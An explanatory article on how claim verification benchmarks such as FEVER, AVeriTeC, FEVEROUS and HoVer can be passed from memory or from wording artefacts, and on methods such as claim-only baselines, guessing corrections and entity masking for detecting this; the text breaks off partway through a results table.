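# How claim verification benchmarks can be passed from memory, and how to design against it

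## What a claim verification test is meant to measure

Claim verification is the task of judging whether a body of evidence supports or refutes a statement. Researchers study it mainly as part of automated fact-checking, but also to catch language models asserting things that their source documents do not contain. They compare systems using benchmarks, which are collections of items with agreed answers. Each item has a claim to judge, the evidence to judge it against (a text, table, database or book), and a verdict, which is the label a system should return.

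"Schindler's List received no awards" is such a claim. The evidence is a sentence from Wikipedia listing the film's seven Academy Awards, and the verdict is "refuted". Many people could give that verdict without reading the sentence. A large language model could too, if its training text mentioned the film often enough, and it would get the same point as a model that used the sentence. What a model can state from training alone is usually called parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

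### FEVER and AVeriTeC

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used the Schindler's List item to show annotators what refuting evidence looks like. The dataset contains 185,445 claims, all made from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the opening sections of popular pages, then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate pass, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence looked for sentences that settled each claim and labelled the claim supported, refuted or "not enough info".

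These labels describe what the evidence supports, which can differ from what is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting, and they told annotators not to use their own world knowledge. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since people can hold two citizenships, so the right label is "not enough info". An annotator who chose "refuted" because they already knew where Shakira comes from would have made a mistake.

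FEVER's claims are artificial and sound artificial. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead uses 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators rebuilt each investigation as questions with answers from web pages, using pages older than the claim where possible. Another annotator then judged the claim from the questions and answers alone, and the dataset excludes claims for which the two verdicts kept differing. AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, for conflicting evidence and for claims that mislead by leaving out context. Journalists mostly investigate doubtful statements, so 62% of the test claims are refuted, and a system that always answers "refuted" scores 62%. The newest claim dates from December 2021, well before current models' training data ends.

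FEVER and AVeriTeC both give credit only when the system also returns suitable evidence, because a correct label alone proves little. The first FEVER system labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return the right sentences. Gaps in the annotation explain part of that difference. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of the system's failures and found that in about 22% of them it had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed. Evidence is even harder to match on the open web. When two sets of AVeriTeC annotators worked separately on the same 100 claims, their questions and answers scored 0.22 against each other, below the paper's recommended pass mark of 0.25 for a system. Even when evidence is required, a model can return the right sentence and still take its verdict from memory.

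### Correct verdicts that bypass the evidence

The most obvious way a model can bypass the evidence is by recalling the answer from memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the FEVER claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". If the sentence supporting this claim is deleted, a model that relies on the evidence should answer "not enough info". A small Llama model still answered "supported" and cited a different sentence that did not support the claim. A model can also invent its justification. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave ChatGPT a claim that a cup of dandelion greens supplies 535% of a day's vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A, it correctly answered "supported" but cited a nonexistent US Department of Agriculture statement that put the vitamin A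 at 338%.

A model can also label a claim correctly without any knowledge of its subject if the wording hints at the label. Such a pattern, left by the way people wrote the items, is called an annotation artefact. One example is "did not" in FEVER's claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims were in refuted ones, although only about a fifth of the training claims are refuted. A model with no knowledge of basketball can therefore answer "refuted" whenever it finds "did not" and usually be right. Thorne and colleagues had noticed the danger while building the dataset. Most annotators in their trials found it hard to negate a claim except by inserting "not", and the team redesigned the writing interface to discourage this, evidently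 without enough effect.

Then there is faulty reasoning that happens to end at the right label. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test*, print the written reasoning of a small model that had to check "Water boils at 100C" against a document giving the boiling point as 212F. The model first equates 100C with 100F, then announces that it must convert, then equates 100C with 212F, and concludes that the document supports the claim. The verdict is correct and the reasoning contradicts itself. (Rao and Callison-Burch present the example as a success, because a larger model that matched surface text had rejected the claim.)

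Errors of this sort can be systematic. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Verification Fails* that benchmark builders usually make a false claim by changing one prominent part of a true one, such as a number, a trend or a name. A model that checks only the most prominent part of each claim will get every such item right. Only claims with a correct prominent part and an error elsewhere will reveal this shortcut.

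A model that relies on recall or artefacts ignores the evidence, while one that reasons badly may have processed all of it. Withholding the evidence therefore exposes recall and artefacts, but does not distinguish between them. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 83% accuracy for models that saw only the claim, and that figure alone cannot show how much of the accuracy comes from knowledge.

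The boiling-water item also shows that a benchmark can't reasonably require a model to use no parametric knowledge, since the document does not explain how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Schuster and colleagues accept that a model may use general knowledge, of geography for instance, as long as it reasons about the evidence provided. Thorne and colleagues were stricter: to refute "Colin Firth is a Gemini" from his date of birth, an annotator also had to add the page giving the dates of the star sign. Whatever outside knowledge a benchmark allows, a workable test is whether the verdict would change if the evidence were different. If the document had put the boiling point at 180F, a model that was checking the claim against it would have switched to "refuted", using the same knowledge of temperature scales.

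### Having seen the item and knowing the facts

Researchers often call recall "contamination", and they use the word for two different things. The first is that the training data contained the test item itself, perhaps the claim together with its label. The second is that the training data did not contain the item, but the model learned the facts that settle the claim. A benchmark builder can address the first by keeping the test set private or by searching the training data for its text. Neither helps against the second, because the facts appear in encyclopaedias and old news stories that have no connection with the benchmark.

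He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu*, define contamination in the sense of known facts: they count a claim as contaminated for a model when the model can supply, from memory, evidence that matches what human fact-checkers used. One of their examples is a claim published on 25 December 2025, that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so a walrus could sleep. The town was Scarborough, the year was 2022, and the BBC had reported it at the time. Another claim, from November 2025, had Barron Trump announcing a run for the US Senate in 2028. No earlier text need have contained that claim, but his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators are both old facts, and together they count heavily against it. (Strictly they show that he could not serve, which makes an announcement unlikely without ruling it out.)

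If a model's training data end before the test claims begin, the model cannot have seen the test items or any news they report during training. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had argued that such a cutoff rules out all leaks from training, but it does not rule out leaks of older facts, as the walrus example shows.

The distinction also matters outside fact-checking. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, notes that a model can use broad knowledge of the world to answer questions it has never seen. Given four attempts at each question and no search tools, one model correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require long searches. That score alone doesn't show whether the model had seen the questions before or only knew the answers.

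### Why recall changes what a score means

The claims people need to check often don't resemble those in the benchmark, so a model that passes by recalling the answers may not be able to check them. He and colleagues note that fact-checking systems are meant mainly for emerging events, which have little or no public record. Many other uses involve documents that were never public, such as a contract, a patient's file or a company's accounts. A high score earned by recalling facts about famous films and rock bands is weak evidence that a model can check claims in any of these cases.

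Facts also change after training ends. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", about the tennis player Simona Halep, which was true until she won in July 2019. A system that checks her Wikipedia page should change its verdict once the page records the victory, whereas a model answering from older training data will keep labelling the claim "supported". Schuster and colleagues also found that "failed to" is one of the phrases that predict "refuted" in FEVER. A model that had learned only this artefact would have been wrong about the claim until Halep won and right afterwards. On a benchmark built after the final, it would outscore the model with outdated knowledge, though neither had checked the evidence.

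A model's memory can be newer than the evidence it is meant to judge from, as well as older. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts repeating it in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the lab-leak hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. A model that judges the claim today may reason from what a fact-checker could have read in April 2020, or it may recall what happened later. A real fact-checker can only do the first, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two.

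### The case for testing knowledge

One can object that knowing things is a real and useful ability, and that spotting a false statement without looking it up is not cheating. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines a task to test this ability. The model receives one short, self-contained claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and no evidence, and the method must return a score for how likely the claim is to be true. The paper's reasons are largely practical: searching for documents takes time, the search may return irrelevant pages, and the usual pipeline leaves much of the model's knowledge unused.

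They compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small open models. The datasets cover obscure facts, 25 languages and claims written by both people and machines, and they include AVeriTeC with its evidence removed. Their own method, INTRA, uses the model's internal activations as it processes the claim, instead of prompting it for a verdict. For each of the middle layers, INTRA combines the activations of all the words into one vector, which a simple classifier turns into a probability that the claim is true. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

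Methods were scored by ROC-AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. INTRA averaged 73.3 across the three small models, the highest of the methods that used no documents. The same models averaged 77.5 with five search snippets per claim. On one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, INTRA matched the search-based method at 77.7 in about a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, reached 84.0 without any documents.

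These results establish that models hold a good deal of usable knowledge about which claims are true. They are a weaker argument against giving models evidence, because five snippets are a poor substitute for reading the sources, and GPT-4.1's lead over the small models may be due entirely to its size. The design is still sound as a test of knowledge. Of the two senses of contamination, only prior exposure to the test items would spoil the result, because the test is meant to measure whether models have learned the facts.

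Recall thus invalidates a score only when someone interprets the score as a measure of checking claims against evidence. Most claim verification benchmarks are intended to measure this. Thorne and colleagues defined FEVER's labels by what the selected sentences support, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims when a second annotator could not reach the same verdict from the evidence. Builders who want their benchmark to measure this have to show that models needed the evidence to get their scores.

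## Running the test without the evidence

The simplest way to find out whether models need the evidence to pass a benchmark is to remove the evidence, rerun the test and see whether a model still scores well above blind guessing. This takes one extra run per model, and benchmark builders can do it before release.

### The procedure

The first step is to count the labels to find the majority baseline, which is the score a system would get by always giving the most common verdict. FEVER's development set, a labelled portion that researchers use for analysis, has 3,333 claims for each of its three verdicts, so its majority baseline is 33.3%. AVeriTeC's is 62%. A score of 65% without evidence would be alarming on FEVER, where it is almost 32 points above the baseline, but nearly meaningless on AVeriTeC, where it is only 3 points above.

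Then give the model each claim alone. Its accuracy is the claim-only baseline. Finally, give it the same claims with the gold evidence, meaning the passages that annotators selected as settling each claim, and subtract:

evidence gain = accuracy with gold evidence − accuracy with the claim alone

Search results are a poor substitute for gold evidence, because bad results can push a model below its claim-only score. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims, using the same prompt each time. The model labelled 81.0% of the claims correctly from the claim alone and 87.3% with gold evidence, but only 38.1% when a simple word-matching search supplied the evidence. Calculating the evidence gain from those search results would give minus 43 percentage points, which mostly reflects the poor quality of the search.

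The drop is informative in another way. Opus had 51 claims right unaided, and the search results cost it at least 27 of them, so it was clearly taking notice of what it was given. A small evidence gain therefore doesn't show that a model ignores evidence. It may only mean that the model's memory and the gold evidence usually lead to the same verdict. (The gain of 6.3 points also rests on a net four claims out of 63. On 55 claims from a climate benchmark, ClimateCheck, the gain was a single claim.)

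The wording of the prompt can distort the comparison. Deng and colleagues used two instructions in otherwise identical formats: "Verify the claim strictly against the provided evidence" and "Verify the claim using general knowledge". If a builder keeps the strict instruction and deletes the evidence, a model that follows the instruction will answer "not enough evidence" every time, and the claim-only baseline will be far too low. If the builder changes the instruction, the evidence gain also includes the effect of the new instruction. A reasonable compromise is to keep the format and label names fixed and change one sentence. With evidence, the prompt might read "Using only the evidence below, answer supported or refuted." Without evidence, it might read "No evidence is available. Using what you know, answer supported or refuted, and if you are unsure choose the more likely answer." Refusals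 should count as errors, and their number should be reported, because frequent refusals will make the score understate how much the model can answer from memory.

These prompts offer only two verdicts because "not enough evidence" describes the evidence more than the claim, and many datasets have no gold evidence to go with that label. FEVER's annotators recorded none, so Thorne and colleagues had to train their system on sentences sampled from a related page or a random one. A builder who leaves the evidence field blank for these items reveals the label and inflates the measured gain from evidence. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor to FEVER that adds tables to the evidence, avoids this problem because its annotators recorded the most relevant passages even for claims they could not verify. Builders can also test on supported and refuted claims only.

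Accuracy also hides which verdict a model falls back on when it doesn't know. Recall shows this: for each class, it is the share of that class's items that the model labels correctly. With two classes, accuracy is the average of the two recalls weighted by class size:

accuracy = s × recall on supported + (1 − s) × recall on refuted

where s is the share of supported claims. When Bernardelle and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters FEVEROUS claims without evidence, its recall was 0.91 on refuted claims and 0.34 on supported ones. It called nearly four claims in five "refuted", and its accuracy of 0.62 gives no hint of that. Macro-F1 is harder to satisfy with a fixed answer. On a balanced two-class test, always answering "refuted" earns 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of only 33%.

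It also helps to keep the verdict on each claim. The evidence gain is the number of claims judged correctly only with the evidence minus the number judged correctly only without it, and the two counts are more useful than their difference.

### FEVER's give-away phrases

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues ran this check on FEVER by training BERT, a small language model from Google, on the benchmark's claims and labels without any evidence. BERT labelled 61.7% of the claims in the development set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 33.3%. The leading system from the FEVER competition, which did read evidence, scored only 8 percentage points higher than BERT.

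To see what BERT could have learned, they looked for two-word phrases that tend to occur with one verdict. The obvious measure is p(l | w), the share of phrase w's occurrences that fall in claims with label l. It is unreliable for rare phrases, since a phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, gets a perfect score. Schuster and colleagues instead ranked phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

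Here p(l) is the label's overall share, so the logarithm is positive when the label is more common with the phrase than overall. The factor p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase and the label occur together, divided by the number of phrase occurrences in the whole dataset, and it gives frequent phrases more weight. For example, a dataset might have 100,000 phrase occurrences, a fifth of them in refuted claims. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in refuted claims, has an LMI of 0.0083 × log(0.83 / 0.2), or about 0.012. A phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, has an LMI of about 0.000016. The frequent phrase's LMI is over 700 times higher, which is appropriate because a model can use that phrase on hundreds of claims.

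The phrases at the top of FEVER's list for "refuted" are mostly negations, such as "did not", "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to". For all of the top ten except "to be", between 78% and 90% of the training occurrences are in refuted claims. The figure for "to be" is 50%, and it makes the list because it is so common. The same phrases predict the label in the development set, where 96% of the occurrences of "yet to" and 97% of the occurrences of "refused to" are in refuted claims. These figures are higher partly because a third of the development claims are refuted, compared with a fifth of the training claims. Thorne and colleagues made sure that no Wikipedia page supplied claims to more than one portion of the data. This separates the facts in each portion but doesn't prevent the same phrasing from recurring, because the same annotation process produced every portion.

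BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, so some of its 61.7% could have come from knowledge it learned there. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an older classifier, InferSent, which starts with a list of numbers, called a word vector, for each word. One version used GloVe vectors, which are based on how words occur together in a large body of text and so carry some information about the world. The other started with random vectors and could learn only from FEVER's training claims. The random version scored 54.1%, 21 points above the majority baseline, with no outside knowledge. The GloVe version scored 57.3%, about 3 points higher.

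Schuster and colleagues inferred that world knowledge was not the main reason for the claim-only scores. This is convincing for the classifiers of 2019, but we can infer little from it about current models. GloVe vectors contain far fewer facts than a large language model's parameters, and even BERT's further 4 points could come from either knowledge or a better classifier. Schuster and colleagues then built a symmetric test set, in which every claim appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so a claim-only model can't beat 50%.

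Later builders tried to keep the phrases out of their datasets. During annotation, Aly and colleagues tracked how strongly words in FEVEROUS claims were associated with each verdict, and found no strong associations. Their claim-only BERT scored 58%, just above a majority baseline of 56%. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, a dataset whose claims need facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. They limited the number of negated claims and chose them so that 60% had no explicit negation word. They also used a language model to make some of the word substitutions, because human annotators kept reusing the same small vocabulary. A claim-only BERT still reached 63.7% on HoVer's balanced development set, so it was using more than explicit negation.

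### A high claim-only score can go with a large gain

In an appendix to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) extended the comparison to two datasets of real claims from fact-checking sites. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, once on the claims alone and once on the claims with the second text each dataset supplies.

| Dataset | Claim alone (%) | With second text (%) | Difference |
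|---|---|---|---|
| Liar-Plus | 28.74 | 20.48 | −8.26 |
| Liar-Plus, true/false only | 72.59 | 70.48 | −2.11 |
| MultiFC | 46.02 | 44.83 | −1.19 |
| FEVER | 61.50 | 88.93 | +27.43 |
| FEVER, supported/refuted only | 79.09 | 92.24 | +13.15 |

FEVER, which is notorious for its give-away phrases, has by far the largest gain. Thorne and Vlachos explain that the second text in Liar-Plus and MultiFC isn't really evidence, so a model can learn little from it. They also think FEVER's claim-only scores come from annotators' shortcuts, while those on the real claims reflect political viewpoints. They consider the shortcuts the more serious problem.

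The paper uses 33% as the baseline for a claim that carries no information about its label, which suits three-way FEVER but can't be right for a true/false task. It doesn't give class shares for Liar-Plus, so the 72.59% score there might come mostly from predicting the majority class. The two FEVER rows also aren't directly comparable, because one leaves out the "not enough info" claims. Dropping those claims raised the claim-only score by nearly 18 points, and most of that increase could come from guessing among two labels instead of three.

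### Five large models on three datasets

Builders should both train a claim-only BERT and prompt a large language model without evidence, because the two test different things. BERT learns the dataset's patterns from thousands of labelled claims. The large language model is given no labels, but it has far more knowledge and may have been trained on the dataset.

Bernardelle and colleagues prompted five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They reduced all the labels to supported and refuted, and sampled FEVEROUS to balance the two. The ranges below cover the five models.

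| Dataset | Claims | Majority baseline | Claim alone | With gold evidence | Evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.14–0.20 |
| HoVer | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.01–0.10 |
| ClimateFEVER | 907 | 0.72 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.01–0.08 |

FEVEROUS does best on this test. A trained claim-only BERT gained almost nothing from the wording of its claims, so the large models' lead of 11 to 14 points over the baseline probably comes mostly from knowledge. Giving the models the evidence raises their scores by more than this knowledge does.

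The claim-only accuracies on ClimateFEVER are much less worrying when compared with the majority baseline, which is about 0.72. Bernardelle and colleagues do not state this baseline, but it follows from solving the accuracy formula above for s, the share of supported claims. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an accuracy of 0.83, with recalls of 0.63 on supported claims and 0.91 on refuted ones, which makes s about 0.29. When the reported precisions are also used to reduce rounding error, the results for all five models imply that about 28% of claims are supported and 72% refuted. The smallest Llama model's claim-only accuracy of 0.72 is therefore no better than answering "refuted" every time.

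The dataset's own paper, *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020), gives the opposite proportions. It counts 655 supported and 253 refuted claims, so 72% of the two-way items are *supported*. (The remaining claims are disputed or lack enough information.) *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) gives matching shares. The most likely explanation is that Bernardelle and colleagues swapped the two classes somewhere between their data and their table. The majority baseline is 0.72 either way, but anyone using the recalls to judge which kind of climate claim models recognise would probably get it backwards.

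The small Llama model was as accurate as a constant answer, but its macro-F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.42 for the constant answer. Although it recognised many claims in both classes, it guessed the rarer verdict too often, which cancelled its advantage in accuracy.

ClimateFEVER's evidence may also be too weak to produce a large gain. An algorithm picked five Wikipedia sentences per claim, and the annotators who judged them agreed poorly, scoring 0.334 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Diggelmann and colleagues mention a claim that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the oceans by six metres, where annotators could count a sentence as support even if it gave a somewhat different figure. A model that read strictly might reject such a sentence, while one that already knew the claim was roughly right would be marked correct.

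HoVer's gains are about as small, but recall doesn't explain them. A model that remembered the answers would do well in both runs, whereas these models do badly in both, reaching at most 0.65 even with the gold evidence. The evidence does help a system that can use it. Jiang and colleagues' BERT, trained on HoVer, went from 63.7% with claims alone to 81.2% with gold evidence, and people scored 90% on a sample of 100. The prompted models evidently struggled to combine facts from several articles, or to draw the line between verdicts where HoVer's annotators did.

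The HoVer line is odd because the dataset's second label, "not supported", merges refuted claims with those the evidence leaves open, and Bernardelle and colleagues had to map it to "refuted". Jiang and colleagues discuss the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American, which is paired with evidence about an English director's film. That evidence leaves the claim open, so the claim is labeled "not supported". But it is true, because Bale starred in *The Fighter*, which the American David O. Russell directed. A model that sees only the claim and correctly labels it true from memory will be marked wrong.

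The HoVer figures also don't match the dataset. The development set has 2,000 supported and 2,000 unsupported claims, but the recalls and precisions for four of the five models imply that about 41% were supported. Only the row for the 70-billion-parameter Llama fits an even split. If the other rows do describe a 41/59 split, their majority baseline is 0.59, and the two models that scored 0.53 and 0.55 without evidence did worse than if they had labelled every claim unsupported. Printing the class counts beside the scores would have exposed both this mismatch and the ClimateFEVER reversal.

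The evidence gain has to be read together with the two scores that produce it. A benchmark builder hopes for a low score without evidence and a high one with it. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports results close to this on biomedical claims, where language models that returned only a label scored 0.331 on claims alone and 0.648 with gold evidence. Articles retrieved from PubMed, the medical literature database, raised the claims-only score only to 0.343.

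### Correcting for guessing

Some of the verdicts that a model gets right without evidence are lucky guesses, and a simple correction estimates how many. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, half true and half false. A model gets 700 right from the claims alone and 850 right with the evidence. Assume that it knows the answer to a share k of the claims and tosses a coin for the rest. Then:

claim-only accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × claim-only accuracy − 1

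With a claim-only accuracy of 0.70, k is 0.40. The model knew 400 claims and guessed on 600, getting 300 of those right by luck. If it still gets the 400 known claims right when it has the evidence, the other 450 correct verdicts must come from the 600 it did not know:

accuracy on unknown claims = (accuracy with evidence − k) / (1 − k) = (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.75

The model's overall accuracy of 85% therefore falls to 75% on the claims where it needed the evidence. Random guessing would still score 50% on those claims, so applying the same correction again suggests that the model answered about 300 of the 600 from the evidence and guessed on the rest.

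With m equally common verdicts, the formula becomes k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m). BERT's 61.7% on three-way FEVER then gives a k of about 43%. RoBERTa's k is 42% on three-way FEVER and 58% on the supported and refuted claims alone, so easier guessing explains only part of the rise in accuracy between those two rows. Claims that were neither supported nor refuted were evidently harder to identify from their wording.

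The estimate depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- **Every claim is either known or a coin toss.** Knowledge and artefacts often give only a hint. A model that was 70% likely to be right on every single claim would also score 700, and there would be no set of 400 known claims to find.
- **Guesses are right half the time.** A model that has learned myths or outdated facts will be confidently wrong on some claims. If it knows 500, is wrong about 100 and guesses on 400, it scores 700 and the formula puts k at 40% instead of 50%. The error can also go the other way. A model that recognises 250 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones, and answers "refuted" to everything else, gets 750 right. The formula then gives 50%, though it knew only 30%.
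- **Known claims stay right when the evidence arrives.** Even gold evidence can talk a model out of a correct verdict. If that happened on 40 of the 400 known claims, the model must have got 490 of the other 600 right, or 82%. The number of verdicts that went from right to wrong puts an upper limit on this loss, since some of them were lucky guesses to begin with.
- **The claim-only run brings out everything the model knows.** A direct question may not do so: Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results from models' internal activations than from asking the same models for a verdict. A passage of evidence may also jog a model's memory, by supplying a full name for instance, and the remembered verdict would then pass for one based on reading.

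When Deng and colleagues removed the sentences that GPT-4o-mini had cited for its verdicts on FEVER, the model kept 45% of its original accuracy. Some of the remaining sentences may have supported the same verdicts, so memory may not explain all of this. But accuracy with evidence, corrected or not, doesn't prove that the model used the evidence.

Using k also doesn't separate memory from give-away phrases. Separating them requires other methods, such as entity masking, which replaces the names, places and dates in a claim with placeholders.

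When the classes are unequal, the two recalls give a better estimate than accuracy does. Suppose the model knows the same share k of each class and answers "refuted" on a share q of the rest. Its recall on refuted claims is k + (1 − k)q, and on supported claims k + (1 − k)(1 − q). When the two are added, q cancels out:

k = recall on supported + recall on refuted − 1

On ClimateFEVER, the smallest and largest Llama models have claim-only accuracies of 0.72 and 0.83, but their k values are nearly the same, at 0.53 and 0.54. Both could answer about the same number of claims, and the large model did better because it fell back on the more common verdict. Swapping the two classes doesn't change k. Across all five models, k ranges from 0.47 to 0.55 on ClimateFEVER, from 0.21 to 0.25 on FEVEROUS and from 0.11 to 0.18 on HoVer.

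The correction also supports the interpretation that HoVer's gains are small because models fail to use the evidence. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose figures do fit balanced classes, the estimated accuracy on unknown claims is 76% on FEVEROUS. On HoVer it is 55% even with the gold evidence provided, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

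## Finding out whether a correct verdict was remembered

Entity masking, which replaces names, places and dates with placeholders, can show whether a model relied on recall or on hints in the wording. A model that relied on phrases such as "did not" should score about as well as before, while one that relied on recall loses the cues it needs.

Lu and Setiawan tried this on AVeriTeC. They found a large effect that barely shows in the accuracy figures, but how much of it comes from memory is harder to determine than their paper suggests.

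### The masking probe

Lu and Setiawan started with the 2,795 AVeriTeC claims whose verdict was either supported or refuted. They dropped 241 in which spaCy, a standard program for tagging names in text, found nothing to mask, leaving 819 supported and 1,735 refuted claims. They gave each of these 2,554 claims to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, without any evidence, and asked it to answer "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. They measured its confidence by the probability of "True" against "False" as its next word. Then they masked the claims and repeated the run.

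| | Original | Masked | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall on supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall on refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Masking the names lowered accuracy by only 3 percentage points, because a gain on refuted claims offset most of the loss on supported ones. The recalls imply that the model labelled about 345 supported claims correctly before masking and only 107 afterwards, a loss of 238. On refuted claims it went from about 1,468 correct to 1,626, a gain of 158. The net loss is 80 claims out of 2,554.

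The gain doesn't mean the model got better at spotting falsehoods. Masking made it answer "False" to 92% of the claims instead of 76%, and since 68% of the claims are refuted, extra "False" answers are usually right. If half the claims had been supported and half refuted, masking would have lowered accuracy from 0.63 to 0.53 at the same per-class recalls.

The estimate k, which is the sum of the two recalls minus 1, allows for this lean towards one label. It falls from 0.27 to 0.07. So most of Qwen's success on bare claims depended on the names, and the wording that remained was little help to it. (A classifier trained on AVeriTeC's labels might get more out of the wording, as BERT did on FEVER.)

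The probe can't show whether the contamination came from the test items themselves or only from the news that settled the claims, because masking disrupts recall of both. Qwen's training data may have included the test items, since AVeriTeC has been public since 2023.

### What else masking removes

One of the paper's examples is the claim "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19". Qwen's confidence that this was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00 after masking. Lu and Setiawan explain the drop by saying that the model could no longer recognise a widely reported outcome. But spaCy had mistaken COVID-19 for a person, so the masked claim was that [GPE_1] (the tag for a country or city) had developed a vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]. A model could sensibly reject that claim whatever it remembers about 2020.

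Masking changes a claim even when it is done correctly. Nobody can say whether "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine" is true without knowing the country, and a model forced to choose may reasonably answer "False". Masking also stops the model from using background knowledge as well as remembered outcomes. A model that had never read about the Russian vaccine might still find the original claim plausible from what it knew about Russian medical research.

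Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how much masking weakens a model's predictions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to read 2,488 transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimate the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. All the calls took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, so memory could hardly matter. When the model read the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. With masked transcripts, the figure was 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the masking method. They attribute the difference to names helping a reader interpret the rest of the text. A plan to lay off 10,000 employees suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may be good news at a profitable technology company, and the two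 announcements look the same after masking.

Masking can also remove too little. After spaCy masked the transcripts, GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies. A slower method reduced this to 9%. It used a language model to mask the text, try to identify the company, and paraphrase the text if it succeeded. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) removed names, dates and share-price movements from company news, but all six commercial models that reached its final screening still recognised the companies far more often than the study's rules allowed. A one-sentence claim has fewer clues than a transcript, but sometimes it has enough to identify its subject. For example, many people could guess who a masked AVeriTeC claim about a rapper running for president refers to.

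A builder who uses masking should therefore read a sample of the masked claims and correct the tagger's mistakes. Asking the model to fill in the placeholders also helps, because masking does little for a claim whose names the model can restore. These checks improve the masking, but they don't show whether a model does worse on masked claims because it can no longer rely on memory or because masking removed information it needed.

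### A control model from before the events

Lu and Setiawan use GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, as a control. Its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it can't remember how those claims turned out. Lu and Setiawan reason that if masking simply makes claims harder to judge, GPT-2-XL should also get worse at recognising true claims when they are masked.

It moved the other way. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686, while Qwen's fell. Lu and Setiawan combine the two changes in a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control's change from that of the model under study:

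Qwen's fall − GPT-2-XL's fall = 0.291 − (−0.292) ≈ 0.582

(The last digit differs because of rounding.) The 95% confidence interval is 0.533 to 0.630, so chance is not a plausible explanation. They conclude that Qwen's fall of 0.291 is mostly due to recall of memorised outcomes. They also ran the probe on phi-4, a second recent model with 14 billion parameters, whose recall on supported claims fell from 0.277 to 0.039.

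Qwen's recall on supported claims was only 0.421 to begin with, so it can't have owed 0.582 of recall to memory. Half of the 0.582 is GPT-2-XL's drift towards "True", which Lu and Setiawan say is unrelated to the content of the claims. Subtracting that drift from Qwen's change makes sense only if the placeholders would have pushed a Qwen without memories towards "True" by the same amount. The two models differ so much in size, age and training that there is no particular reason to expect this.

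Lu and Setiawan recognised part of this problem. Masking might just push each model towards its default answer, "False" for Qwen and "True" for GPT-2-XL. To check, they compared how far masking lowered each model's confidence on true claims and on false claims. A push unrelated to the truth should affect both groups equally and cancel out in the comparison.

| Model | Fall in confidence, true claims | Fall in confidence, false claims | Difference |
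|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.279 | 0.089 | 0.190 |
| phi-4 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
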